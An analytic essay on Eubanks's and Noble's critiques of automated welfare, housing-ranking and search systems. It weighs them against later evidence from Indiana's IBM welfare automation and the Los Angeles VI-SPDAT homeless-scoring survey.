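# Automated systems and existing inequality: Virginia Eubanks's and Safiya Noble's accounts, and the evidence since

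## What did Eubanks and Noble claim?

Software now helps to decide who qualifies for food aid, which homeless person gets the next available flat, which reports of child abuse investigators follow up, and which web pages a searcher sees first. Officials and companies adopted such systems partly to save money and partly because they hoped that putting every case through the same procedure would be fairer. In 2018 two American scholars published books that challenged this hope. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany in New York State, wrote *Automating Inequality*, about public services for the poor. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor of information studies in Los Angeles who had previously spent twelve years in marketing and advertising, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, about commercial search engines, mainly Google. Both argued that the new systems perpetuate long-standing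 disadvantages of class, race and gender, and often make them worse.

Other writers made similar criticisms. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who had worked on Wall Street, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016, about mathematical models that encode human prejudice and tend to punish the poor. Noble quotes her with approval, and Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed Eubanks's book for the legal journal Jotwell, recommended reading O'Neil's alongside it. By the autumn of 2018, a reviewer in American Scientist (2018) pointed to a "sizable stack" of books on the abuses of big data, including Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*.

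### How they worked

Eubanks had taught and organised around technology in poor neighbourhoods for about twenty years before she came to the subject, much of that time in her home town of Troy, New York. Early in 2000 Dorothy Allen, a young mother on welfare, told her that a caseworker routinely looked through the purchase records of her benefits card. Allen added a warning for the middle class: "You're next." Eubanks tells the story in her introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent reprinted. From 2014 she studied three systems: Indiana's attempt to automate welfare applications, a Los Angeles registry that matches homeless people to housing, and a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children will come to harm. Allen's story explains why, in each place, Eubanks approached organisations close to the affected families before she spoke to officials, caseworkers,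 police officers and scholars. According to a Harvard Law School report on a talk she gave, this distinguishes her work from similar studies, which start with the administrators and developers.

Over three years, Eubanks conducted 105 interviews, sat in on family court, watched a child abuse hotline at work, filed freedom of information requests and read court records. She picked her three cases because they get steadily harder, technically and ethically, and because they are in different regions. Her approach is a good way to find out how harm comes about and what it is like to live with, but it cannot establish how common the harm is across the country, because she did not choose the three places as a representative sample.

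Noble studied first pages of search results, collected between 2009 and 2015. Her best-known example is the pornography that Google returned for the words "black girls". She uses close reading, a method by which scholars of literature and of race examine what a text means and what conditions produced it. She interprets each page of results in light of the history of how American media have depicted Black women. She takes from Black feminist thought the idea that race and gender shape each other. She argues that research on race tends to treat men as the typical case and research on gender tends to treat white women as the typical case, so both tend to overlook Black women. Noble acknowledges that her approach is limited because she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches", which she expected to be out of date by the time anyone read the book. A researcher can use close reading to show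 that a result appeared and explain why it matters, but needs an algorithm audit to learn how often such results appear. An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs or effects, often done by outsiders.

### From the poorhouse to the database

Eubanks begins her history with the poorhouse, which her grandparents' generation still feared. Boston built the first American poorhouse in 1662, but poorhouses became the main way of dealing with poverty only after the depression of 1819, which put about half a million people out of work. Her first chapter, published by Macmillan as *From Poorhouse to Database*, describes how commentators then worried less about hunger than about "pauperism", or dependence on public aid. Josiah Quincy III, who reported on the question for Massachusetts in 1821, divided the poor into the "impotent", who were too old, young or sick to work, and the "able", who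 he thought were shirking. Towns gave food and fuel to both groups without distinguishing between them, which Quincy thought encouraged idleness. He proposed requiring anyone who wanted public help to enter a poorhouse.

New York followed the same logic and built 55 county poorhouses within about a decade. Troy's poorhouse, the House of Industry, operated from 1821 to 1954. Legislators who investigated it in 1857 found that the keepers had locked mentally ill people in cells measuring four and a half by seven feet for up to six months at a time. The county superintendent had won the contract to run it by offering to keep each inmate for a dollar a week, and he also had unlimited use of their labour.

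A later generation of reformers wanted to sort the poor with better information. Josephine Shaw Lowell, a founder of the Charity Organization Society of New York City, argued in 1884 that relief without a prior moral investigation created poverty. Her movement called its approach "scientific charity". Investigators examined every part of an applicant's life and checked the story with neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy. Eubanks sees the files they compiled as the ancestors of today's welfare databases. She tells this history in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, where she stresses that the reformers believed they were removing bias, which they understood as individual and deliberate, like the favouritism of a corrupt official. Meanwhile the movement refused aid to newly freed African Americans, supported limits on immigration and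 contributed to eugenics, the project of improving a population by controlling who has children.

Public welfare in the twentieth century maintained the old division. As Wykstra (2018) summarises the book, new rules pushed many people of colour and never-married mothers towards stingy and punitive forms of aid. A welfare rights movement successfully challenged those rules in the late 1960s. By about 1970, nearly half of all people below the poverty line received public assistance, as did four-fifths of poor children. Eubanks told CityLab (2018) that she had expected to find the first welfare computers in archives from the 1980s or 1990s, but found them in the late 1960s and early 1970s, as recession and a backlash against the civil rights movement set in. The share of poor people on cash aid then fell to 30 percent about a decade after 1973, and to under 10 percent by the time she wrote.

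The timing alone does not show that computers caused the fall, because legislators were also rewriting the rules on who could claim, above all in the welfare reform of the 1990s. Eubanks describes the technology as a product of public hostility to the poor as much as a cause of hardship. She uses the term "digital poorhouse" for the databases, scores and rules through which agencies now monitor and manage poor people, and calls it "more evolution than revolution". Much of her argument depends on the comparison with the poorhouse, which is strongest on aims and assumptions. Quincy, Lowell and the designers of modern welfare software all started from the belief that there was not enough help for everyone, and set out to separate those who deserve it from those who do not.

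### Why a search engine is not a library

In October 2013 the United Nations ran advertisements that placed Google's search suggestions over the mouths of women. Google had suggested completing "women should" with "stay at home" and "be slaves". The agency behind the campaign treated the suggestions as a reflection of public opinion. Noble objects that this blames only the users, and not the company that chooses how to rank results and suggest searches.

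She bases her argument on how Google works and who pays for it. PageRank, the company's original ranking method, treats links between web pages much as scholars treat citations, so a page counts as important if many others link to it. Noble, who trained in a field that studies citation, notes that web pages, unlike scholarly articles, aren't reviewed before others can link to them. A link, like a citation, also doesn't show whether the person who made it agrees with what it points to.

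Advertising money is another concern, and Google's founders raised it before they had a company. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998), then Stanford students, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers as a top result for "cellular phone". They wrote that a company selling ads to phone makers would find it hard to justify that result to them. They concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine run by academics.

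Noble quotes the passage as a forecast of what Google became, but the forecast is about phone companies and airlines, so she needs a further premise to apply it to the treatment of Black women. She argues from media history that demeaning images of women of colour have long been profitable in the United States, so a ranking that follows money and the habits of the majority will move them up. A great deal of her argument depends on the factual question of how far money influences the unpaid results, which Google lists separately from its advertisements.

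Noble acknowledges that critics in her discipline have documented how the subject headings of the Library of Congress and the Dewey Decimal System misrepresented women, Black people, Asian Americans, Jews and Roma. But a library exists to inform the public, and its catalogue is maintained by trained people with a duty to that public. Google, in her words, "creates advertising algorithms, not information algorithms", and it keeps them secret.

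Two of Noble's terms have entered general use. "Algorithmic oppression" means racism and sexism that are part of how information systems normally work, rather than accidental faults. "Technological redlining" means digital decisions that deepen racial inequality, and is named after lenders' past practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

### The basic terms

The disputed systems are of different kinds. An automated eligibility system, such as Indiana's, uses software and remote processing to decide by fixed rules whether a person qualifies for a benefit. If it goes wrong, someone who knows the rules can in principle find the error. A predictive risk model estimates from past records how likely a future event is for a person or family, and gives the decision-maker a risk score. In Allegheny County, the score goes to hotline staff, who decide whether to investigate a report, a decision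 called screen-in. The scores can only be checked across many families, by seeing how often the predicted event followed, because there is no rulebook to check a single score against. The Los Angeles registry, which ranks people by their answers to a survey, falls between the two kinds.

Models also need an outcome to predict, and the thing officials care about is often too rare or too hidden to count. They then use a proxy, something measurable that takes its place. The Allegheny developers used placement in foster care as a proxy for abuse, so what their model predicts is a decision by the agency and the courts. Proxies do not require statistics. In 2014 Governor Paul LePage of Maine published a list of 3,650 occasions on which welfare recipients had drawn cash at smoke shops, liquor stores or machines outside the state, and let the place of withdrawal stand for what people had bought.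 The list covered about a third of one percent of 1.1 million withdrawals. (Eubanks prints 0.03 percent, which looks like a slip of the decimal point.)

Every such system makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive flags someone it should not, and a false negative misses someone it should have flagged. When the event is rare, even a good model can produce more false positives than correct flags. Suppose that 20 families in 1,000 will harm a child, and that a model catches 18 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 980. It flags 116 families, 98 of them wrongly. A stricter threshold would spare some of the 98 but probably miss more of the 20. Which error matters more to someone depends on their role. In the Harvard talk, Eubanks recalled that parents in Allegheny County feared being false positives, while the hotline staff feared false negatives.

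Researchers on fairness also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as a benefit or a flat. Representational harm is the demeaning, stereotyped or missing depiction of a group. Eubanks writes mainly about allocative harm and Noble about representational harm. Some harms fit neither label well, such as an unwarranted visit from a child abuse investigator, or administrative burden, which is the time, paperwork and stress of getting or keeping a benefit. Someone may spend two months making phone calls to win back food aid, and a count of denials would not measure that burden.

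### Claims that evidence can test

Put together, the two books make four claims, which can stand or fall separately.

Eubanks and Noble both argue that these systems reproduce old inequalities. Eubanks focuses mainly on class, followed closely by race, while Noble writes about race and gender together. The obvious evidence is a disparity, a difference between groups in how often something happens to them. A disparity alone proves little about the software, since the groups may differ in need or circumstances. A conditional disparity, which compares people of equal estimated risk, is stronger evidence. But it relies on the risk estimate, which may itself be biased if officials have watched one group more closely than another.

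Eubanks, more than Noble, claims that the systems increase inequality. She told CityLab that they act "more like intensifiers or amplifiers". One mechanism she proposes is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data from which it later learns or is judged. Poor people leave more records because they use public services, those records bring them under suspicion, and the suspicion leads to more records being kept. In Maine, legislators responded to LePage's list with a bill to make welfare families keep every cash receipt for a year. Noble also writes of deepening inequality, but snapshots of result pages cannot measure a change. Testing this claim requires knowing what happened before the software was introduced, or what human staff would have decided without it. That comparison is especially necessary because, as Eubanks grants, caseworkers have been biased too.

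Eubanks and Noble agree almost entirely on the third claim, that apparent neutrality hides the problem. Eubanks argues that the tools move bias from the front desk, where a client might notice it, into data and design choices that few people ever see. In 2015 her own insurer refused more than $62,000 in surgery claims after an attack on her partner, and blamed a missing date in a database. She suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged the claims, but she writes that she will never know. For search, Noble cites a 2012 survey by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, in which 73 percent of search engine users said that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy, while 62 percent did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. The survey did not measure whether people also come to believe the stereotypes they see.

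Finally, both say that the cause is structural, so fixing individual faults will not end the harm. Neither argument depends on bad intent. Fine (2018) observes in *Coded prejudice*, her review of the two books, that Noble does not accuse Google of racist or sexist intent, and Eubanks credits the Allegheny officials with excellent motives. They differ over what the structure is. For Eubanks, it is a political choice to ration help, which better software cannot undo, and she wants benefits that reach everyone as a right. For Noble, it is a private company's control over public information, and she wants regulation and the break-up of monopolies.

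This is the hardest of the four claims to test. Google had removed most of the pornography from the "black girls" results by 2012. A sceptic can call that a fault repaired, and Noble can answer that similar faults kept turning up elsewhere. If every new fault counts for the claim and no repair counts against it, no evidence could disprove it, and it has little content. It becomes testable if it is taken to predict that, after the repairs, new faults will still fall mainly on the same groups, or that a well-built tool in an underfunded service will serve poor people no better than a bad one.

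## What happened when Indiana automated its welfare offices?

Indiana officials halted the rollout of an automated eligibility system after it had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, leaving ordinary caseworkers in the rest. This split later let economists measure the system's effects. The state and its main contractor, IBM, then spent nine years suing each other, and the judges described in their rulings how the system worked and what each side had promised, both in detail.

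### From a caseworker to a queue

Mitch Daniels, who won the governorship in November 2004, called Indiana's system "America's worst welfare system", with some justification. According to the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014), the state had the worst record in the country for moving people from welfare into work, and analysts had found that clients made more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices a year. Officials also worried that caseworkers who knew their clients personally could help them cheat. One caseworker had conspired with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. But the state's food stamp error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and below those of Ohio and Michigan, according to the economists Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*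 (2023).

On 27 December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies including ACS Human Services. People would apply online or by telephone, and staff would process their cases centrally. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres, though the state kept the final say on who was eligible.

Before automation, a local caseworker had a fixed list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Afterwards, a computer placed tasks in a queue, workers took the next one, and clients who phoned spoke to a different operator each time. Many operators had little training in the new system. IBM also wanted every record to be electronic, so clients had to resubmit documents that the state already had on paper, and some could not find them in time.

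### "Failure to cooperate"

The system handled food stamps (now called SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, which pays the medical costs of people with low incomes. Recipients of all three must prove their eligibility when they apply and again at regular intervals. In Indiana, applicants had an interview and then received Form 2032, a checklist on which the interviewer had ticked the kinds of proof required, such as evidence of age, identity or bank balances. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued the state over the process, says that an applicant might have to submit as many as 20 or 30 documents, and that the agency would reject the application if one was missing.

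The agency then sent a notice with a code and a stock phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", but did not specify which document was missing. The applicant might already have sent it, since Eubanks counts about 11,000 papers waiting to be processed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. Wu and Meyer take both numbers from her book, so they do not independently confirm them.

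Omega Young received a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid. She was in hospital with ovarian cancer and phoned her local office to explain that she could not make the appointment. The state cut her off anyway, for "failure to cooperate". Eubanks said in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018) that Young could no longer afford her medication or rent, and lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. Young died on 1 March 2009. Her appeal succeeded the next day, and the state restored her benefits. When Indiana later sued IBM, its complaint included a patient with terminal cancer whose story closely matches hers.

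Sheila Perdue, who wears hearing aids in both ears, had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when her renewal came due in December 2007. She could not hear the interviewer over the phone, and the interviewer refused her request to meet in person. Nobody at one of the agency's help centres would help her with the forms, so she filled them in as best she could. Months later, as the ACLU of Indiana recounts, the agency told her it was ending her benefits because she had failed to cooperate.

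Perdue and other claimants won much of their case in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The Indiana Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the notices violated the constitutional right to due process, because people could not tell from them what they had done wrong. The state argued that applicants could work out the reason by comparing the notice with their Form 2032. The court replied that leaving people to deduce the reasons for a denial "is no process at all". It also relied on an older federal ruling, which reasoned that people tend to assume a government agency has decided correctly, so mistakes go uncorrected unless the agency gives its reasons.

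But the state won on two points. It could still refuse food stamps to people who failed to cooperate, and it did not have to give Perdue a caseworker, although it had to accommodate her disability. The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with changes to how the agency takes applications. At the time of the ruling, one of the organisation's lawyers told the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ that the problem persisted even though the state had modified the system.

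### The contract and the lawsuits

Eubanks said in Sumo Logic's *What happens when your Medicaid is revoked while you're in a hospital*, an interview on a software company's blog, that there were no metrics for whether the system's decisions were correct. She was nearly right for as long as the system ran, although the contract did contain some. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) describes penalties and incentives for accurate processing, with a stricter measure of errors than the state had used before. These were to start only once every county had switched over, a stage the contract called "Steady State", but the project never reached it.

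Eubanks reports that call centre workers were sometimes so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their performance look more timely. The penalties for inaccuracy had not yet begun. Denied applicants could reapply or appeal, but either could take months.

The state was pleased with the new system for most of 2008. In October the head of the agency's welfare division rated IBM mostly nine or ten out of ten in a satisfaction survey, and in December Daniels called the system "far better than what preceded it". Young lost her Medicaid that same autumn. The praise probably shows how little officials could learn about wrongful denials from the measures they had.

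IBM blamed the recession, the floods that hit Indiana in 2008, and the state's additions to its work. Unemployment in the state more than doubled in the recession, and officials enlarged the company's task eleven times, once to add a health insurance plan that drew far more applications than they had forecast. The trial court agreed that the recession and the floods had contributed to the early difficulties. But IBM had never used the contract's procedures for seeking relief from either, and the first twelve counties had trouble with unanswered calls and late decisions as soon as they switched to the new system.

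The rollout stopped in January 2009. In March the agency's new head, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and that summer federal officials warned Indiana that it was breaking federal rules. In September Murphy acknowledged that IBM had improved the technology and added staff, but said that applications were moving no faster. She dismissed the company, effective 14 December 2009. In the replacement system, which the state called a hybrid, local offices again decided who was eligible and staff met more clients face to face. The state kept part of the technology but changed how the work was organised, which fits the computer scientist Ernest Davis's view that the failure was organisational.

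The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. IBM won at trial in 2012, when the judge found that it had not committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify cancelling the contract for cause. IBM said in Law360 (2012) that the court had recognised "numerous and substantial benefits" of its work. The Court of Appeals reversed the judge's finding in 2014, holding that IBM had failed at "providing timely services to the poor", the most basic part of the job. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that the breach was material, though it judged IBM by the contract's performance standards rather than the contract's broad aims.

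In 2017 a new trial judge, Heather Welch, set the state's damages at $128 million. She subtracted $49.5 million that the state owed IBM for equipment and for subcontracts the state had taken over, leaving about $78 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM awarded post-judgment interest to 2017 in long-running dispute*. IBM told Fortune (2017) that the decision was "contradicted by the facts and the law" and appealed. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in June 2019. On rehearing in October, it settled the last question by ruling that interest on IBM's share ran from March 2018 (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). One justice dissented from the damages. IBM had by then received $437 million for its work. The people who had lost benefits were not parties to the case, and the damages went to the state.

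### How many people lost benefits?

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks (2018) reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 percent more than in the previous three. Ordinary caseworkers must have issued some of these denials, because the count covers the whole state, but 33 counties never switched to IBM's automated system, and it ran for only 26 months even where it started first. The recession also increased the number of applications, and a 50 percent rise in applications would raise denials by 50 percent even if staff were no stricter than before.

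She also reports that the combined error rate climbed from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. That rate counts both mistakes that cost clients money and mistakes in their favour, and the two did not necessarily both rise. Wu and Meyer found in federal audits of food stamp cases that overpayments in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country.

To learn how many people went without help, one needs to compare enrolment with what it would have been under the old system. Denial counts can mislead because some denials are correct, and because someone whom the state refuses twice and accepts on the third attempt adds two denials but is enrolled in the end. The counts also miss people who hear about the call centres and never apply, although their absence does show up in enrolment.

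Wu and Meyer did this with state records on nearly three million recipients, linked to federal tax records. Their study first appeared as a discussion paper, and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* has accepted it but not yet published it in an issue. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not.

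An invented example shows why the second group matters. Suppose that 100,000 people in the automated counties receive food stamps before the switch and 93,500 a year later, a fall of 6.5 percent. In the other counties, a recession pushes enrolment up by 10 percent. If the automated counties had followed the same path, they would have had 110,000 recipients. They have 16,500 fewer, so automation has cut enrolment by 15 percent, more than twice the 6.5 percent fall.

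One year after a county switched to the automated system, food stamp enrolment had fallen by 15 percent, TANF enrolment by 24 percent and Medicaid enrolment by 4 percent.

| | SNAP (food aid) | TANF (cash aid) | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often recipients must renew | Every 6 to 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Share of new recipients still enrolled after a year | 52% | 30% | 76% |
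| Effect on enrolment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Effect on the share leaving each month, in percentage points | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| Effect on enrolment six years after the switch | −3% (not statistically significant) | None | −2% |

The method assumes that, without automation, enrolment in both groups of counties would have moved in parallel. The state deliberately began outside the biggest cities rather than choosing counties at random, so the automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural, and Wu and Meyer left the two most populous counties out of the comparison. But food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years before the switch, through booms and recessions, and unemployment followed similar paths in both afterwards. That weakens IBM's defence, since the comparison counties went through the same recession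 without the same losses. Leaving out the counties with the worst floods hardly changed the results.

Wu and Meyer also checked enrolment in programmes that the automation should not have affected. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed. Enrolment in free school meals and in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 percent, and the drop in Supplemental Security Income was statistically significant. That could mean that something besides the software was reducing enrolment in these counties. Wu and Meyer suggest instead that caseworkers used to tell clients about other programmes, and that clients who lost their caseworkers lost this advice. Even if something else caused the whole drop, it would be too small to explain the falls in food stamps and TANF.

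### Who dropped out

Enrolment fell because of administrative burden. The software didn't change the rules on who qualified, but people had to do more work to prove that they did, and a single mistake was more likely to end their claim.

The losses were largest in the programmes that demanded proof most often, which fits that explanation. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income. To check whether TANF recipients, who are poorer on average, were simply less able to cope, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, enrolment among them fell by 11.5 percent in TANF, 4.2 percent in food stamps and almost nothing in Medicaid. Because the people were the same, the difference had to come mostly from the demands of each programme.

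Economists have two opposing theories about whom such burdens keep out. In the first, people who could manage without a small benefit won't spend hours on the telephone for it, so more of the money goes to those who need it. In the second, people who are ill, disabled or under severe financial strain find the paperwork hardest, so the burdens keep out those who most need help.

Wu and Meyer found evidence of both in Indiana, at different stages. Among new applicants for food stamps, automation mainly deterred the better off. Those who still got in had incomes about 9 percent lower, and were more often disabled, than expected from the trend in the other counties. At renewal, the pattern reversed. People who left the programme had incomes about 8 percent lower than expected, had been on it longer, and were more often disabled. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that people with little need of a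 benefit tend to appear as first-time applicants, while those who depend on it have to renew it repeatedly.

The evidence offers Daniels's officials some support. As a group, the people who remained on food stamps were slightly needier than before. The fall in overpayments also suggests that some of those who stayed away were not entitled to help, and deterring such people was one of the state's aims. But the state could have discouraged marginal applicants without cutting off established recipients, and Wu and Meyer conclude that wrongful refusals were concentrated among needier people.

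Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, show how easily renewal goes wrong even without a failed computer project. They compared food stamp recipients who had early and late dates for their renewal interviews. The date is unrelated to whether a person qualifies, but a late one leaves less time to rebook a missed appointment, and it cut successful renewals by 22 percent. Most of those who dropped out soon returned, but a quarter stayed off food stamps for more than a year. Those who dropped out were as needy as the average recipient.

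Indiana is strong evidence for Eubanks's argument about class. Food stamp enrolment fell 8 percentage points more in the poorer counties than in the others, and TANF enrolment fell 14 points more. The people who lost benefits at renewal were also poorer than those who would otherwise have left. The evidence on race is weaker. People who left food stamps in the automated counties were 3.5 percent more likely to be non-white than the comparison implied, but those counties were 93 percent white, and Indianapolis never switched to the automated system.

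Enrolment mostly recovered after the state dismissed IBM. TANF enrolment recovered fully, probably because adults in Indiana can receive it for only 24 months, so within a few years nearly everyone on it had joined under the new arrangements. Medicaid enrolment, which had fallen least, was still 2 percent lower in the automated counties four years after the system closed, and Wu and Meyer have not tested why.

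One possible reason is that people stay on Medicaid for a long time. The number leaving had hardly changed, so the gap must have opened mainly because fewer people joined. About three-quarters of new recipients are still enrolled a year later. If the same share stayed on each year, about a third of the people who failed to join in 2009 would still have been on Medicaid in 2013 had they joined, compared with under one percent for TANF. This explanation holds only if few of them applied again later. The Medicaid gap is also less certain than the falls in food stamps and TANF. IBM switched counties to the new system in three large batches, and once Wu and Meyer allow for this, the Medicaid loss is no longer statistically significant.

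## How did Los Angeles rank homeless people for housing?

Indiana used software to decide who qualified for benefits, and everyone who qualified had a right to them, but homeless people in Los Angeles have no right to a subsidised flat. Far more people qualify than there are places, so officials have to choose who goes first. A 2025 count found 67,777 homeless people in most of Los Angeles County, according to HeySoCal's *LAHSA finalizes 2025 homelessness count data* (2025). The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, or LAHSA, reports 27,994 placements in permanent housing for 2024. The placements can't be subtracted from the count, because the count is a snapshot and people lose their homes throughout the year.

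Until the 2010s nobody kept a current list of homeless people across the county, and people had to find their own way through separate waiting lists, which Eubanks writes took patience and luck. Charities, funders and public agencies then built a replacement, coordinated entry, to match people to housing across the county "using a single assessment tool", as Home For Good's *Coordinated Entry System* puts it. Eubanks dates the system from 2013, but *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a study by USC and UCLA researchers, traces the first work to 2010. After trials on Skid Row, the centre of homelessness downtown, the system covered the whole county by 2014. Since 2012 the federal housing department has also required local agencies that take its money to assess homeless people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first.

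### Seventeen points

The assessment tool was a survey called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consultancy OrgCode wrote with the charity Community Solutions. It took 20 to 30 minutes. Outreach workers read it aloud, asking people where they slept, how often they had gone to an emergency room, whether anyone had attacked them, and whether they did risky things such as exchanging sex for money, running drugs or sharing needles.

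The answers earned up to 17 points under the rules in Los Angeles County's *Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System For Individuals Survey Packet* (2018). Anyone with 8 points or more went forward for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support staff and no time limit. A score of 4 to 7 pointed to rapid re-housing, which is temporary help with rent. For anyone below 4, the recommendation was "No housing intervention".

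Two invented applicants, Ellen and Paul, have both lived in tents for two years. Ellen is 61, has heart disease and no income, and has gone to an emergency room four times in the past six months. She tells the interviewer that drinking and depression have each made her lose an apartment. Paul is 45, has lung disease and owes money to a former landlord. In the past six months the police have told him to move along three times and locked him up for one night. He also lost his last home because of drinking and depression, but he answers no when the interviewer asks about them.

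| What earns the point | Ellen | Paul | Paul, if he mentions drink and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeping outdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Homeless for a year or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four or more emergency or police contacts in six months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No income, or a debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Physical health | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drink or drugs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mental health | 1 | 0 | 1 |
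| All three health problems together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total out of 17** | **9** | **5** | **8** |

Ellen goes forward for a permanent home and Paul for short-term rent help. If Paul had answered two questions frankly, he would have reached the threshold. He would have gained a point for each answer and a third for having all three kinds of health problem. The scoring is also coarse, since a person who says yes to one of the six questions on physical health gets the same single point as a person who says yes to all six.

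A high score did not guarantee a home, because applicants also needed documents such as a birth certificate, and then a vacancy. Many did not know how they ranked. Surveyors had instructions in their packet not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, on the grounds that people should not be "referred to as numbers". Chantel Jones, whose case appears in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People Experiencing* (2023), learned she had scored too low for housing and kept asking her case manager why. "He didn't know," she said. Like the claimants in Indiana, she was given no reason that she could contest.

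### What Eubanks objected to

Eubanks follows two people through the system. Monique Talley, who had been staying in a shelter, got an apartment of her own through coordinated entry. Gary Boatwright, who was in his sixties and living in a tent, took the survey more than once but was not housed.

Eubanks credits the system with housing people like Talley and with replacing a scramble for housing that depended heavily on chance. Its supporters also hoped that good data on unmet need would persuade the public to pay for more housing. Voters approved a $1.2 billion housing bond in 2016 and a sales tax for homeless services in 2017, though that doesn't show the survey data persuaded them.

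Eubanks's main objection is that ranking people better does not create more homes. Most people who took the survey got no home from it, and its main effect on them was to put intimate facts about them in a shared database. The consent form was valid for seven years. People could withdraw their consent, but organisations that had already served them kept access to the information. People could also refuse to sign and still receive services, although anyone hoping for a home had good reason to cooperate.

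Eubanks also objects that the information could reach the police. The consent form lists service providers, housing groups and healthcare providers as recipients and does not mention the police, but it refers to a fuller privacy notice, available on request. Eubanks found that this notice allowed disclosure to the Los Angeles police. Federal standards let an agency answer an officer's spoken request without a warrant, but the agency may disclose only identifying details such as a name, address and date of birth. The survey answers therefore had more protection than her account may suggest, although an address is enough for the police to find someone.

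Eubanks's third complaint is that the model counts jail as housing, so Boatwright, who was later arrested, would look less vulnerable when he came out. The survey form only partly supports this. A night in a cell counts towards the point for emergency and police contacts, and it gave Paul the fourth contact he needed. But a long stay can break the year of continuous homelessness that earns another point. Under federal rules, 90 days or more in jail also interrupts the record a person needs to count as chronically homeless, so they could lose their place in the queue for the many supportive homes reserved for that group.

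### Do the scores understate Black people's needs?

The VI-SPDAT gives no points for race, yet white people tend to score higher. C4 Innovations' *CES Racial Equity Analysis* (2019) found that people of colour had lower average scores than white people in data from four local homelessness systems. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys dating back to 2016. White people scored in the "high acuity" range, meaning most in need, more often than Black people, and the gap persisted from year to year. The Los Angeles Times (2023) published the same analysis, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

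A racial gap in scores does not necessarily mean the scoring is biased. According to Los Angeles County (2025), Black people are 9 percent of the population and 31 percent of homeless people. If some Black people are homeless only because of poverty and discrimination, the average homeless white person might really be in worse health than the average homeless Black person. To find out, researchers have to compare scores with what happened to people later.

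In 2021, Laura Petry and colleagues compared scores with returns to homelessness among single adults. In a 2022 paper, Courtney Cronley examined how the survey treats race and gender together. Later researchers cite both papers as evidence of racial bias. Petry and four of her 2021 co-authors also worked on the USC study, so the results of those two studies are not wholly independent.

The USC team took 71,747 surveys that 54,543 people had completed between July 2015 and October 2018, and used linked county records to check what happened to each person over the next two years. They counted someone as harmed if that person visited a county hospital or emergency room, had a mental health crisis, was jailed or put on probation, was diagnosed with addiction, or died.

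The survey barely predicted any of this. Given one randomly chosen person who came to harm and one who did not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the person who came to harm higher about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. County records predicted harm much better. A model using about a hundred pieces of information from them ranked such pairs correctly 83 percent of the time.

USC then looked only at people who did come to harm and compared the risk the survey had assigned them beforehand. The average was about 46 percent for white people and 40 percent for Black people. Latino people averaged about three points below white people. This is a conditional disparity, because everyone in the comparison met the same definition of vulnerability.

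But the finding depends on that definition of harm. Jail and probation reflect what police and courts did as well as what a person needed. If the police arrest Black homeless people more readily, some of the Black people who "came to harm" were no more vulnerable than white people whom the police left alone, and the survey's lower scores for them may have been accurate. USC chose the list of harms with advisers, some of whom had been homeless, but they could choose only from what county agencies had recorded.

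The most likely explanation for the bias is that Black applicants tell interviewers less. Staff often gave the survey at a first meeting, and it asks about drugs, jail and mental illness, which people may have good reason to hide from an official. As Paul's case shows, withholding this information can hurt an applicant's chances of housing. When USC surveyed 45 service providers in 2020, just over half named clients' trust as a serious problem. Only 6 percent thought the housing survey worked very well for Black clients, and only 13 percent thought so for white clients. In interviews, staff and clients asked for time to build trust first and for more sensitivity to culture and trauma.

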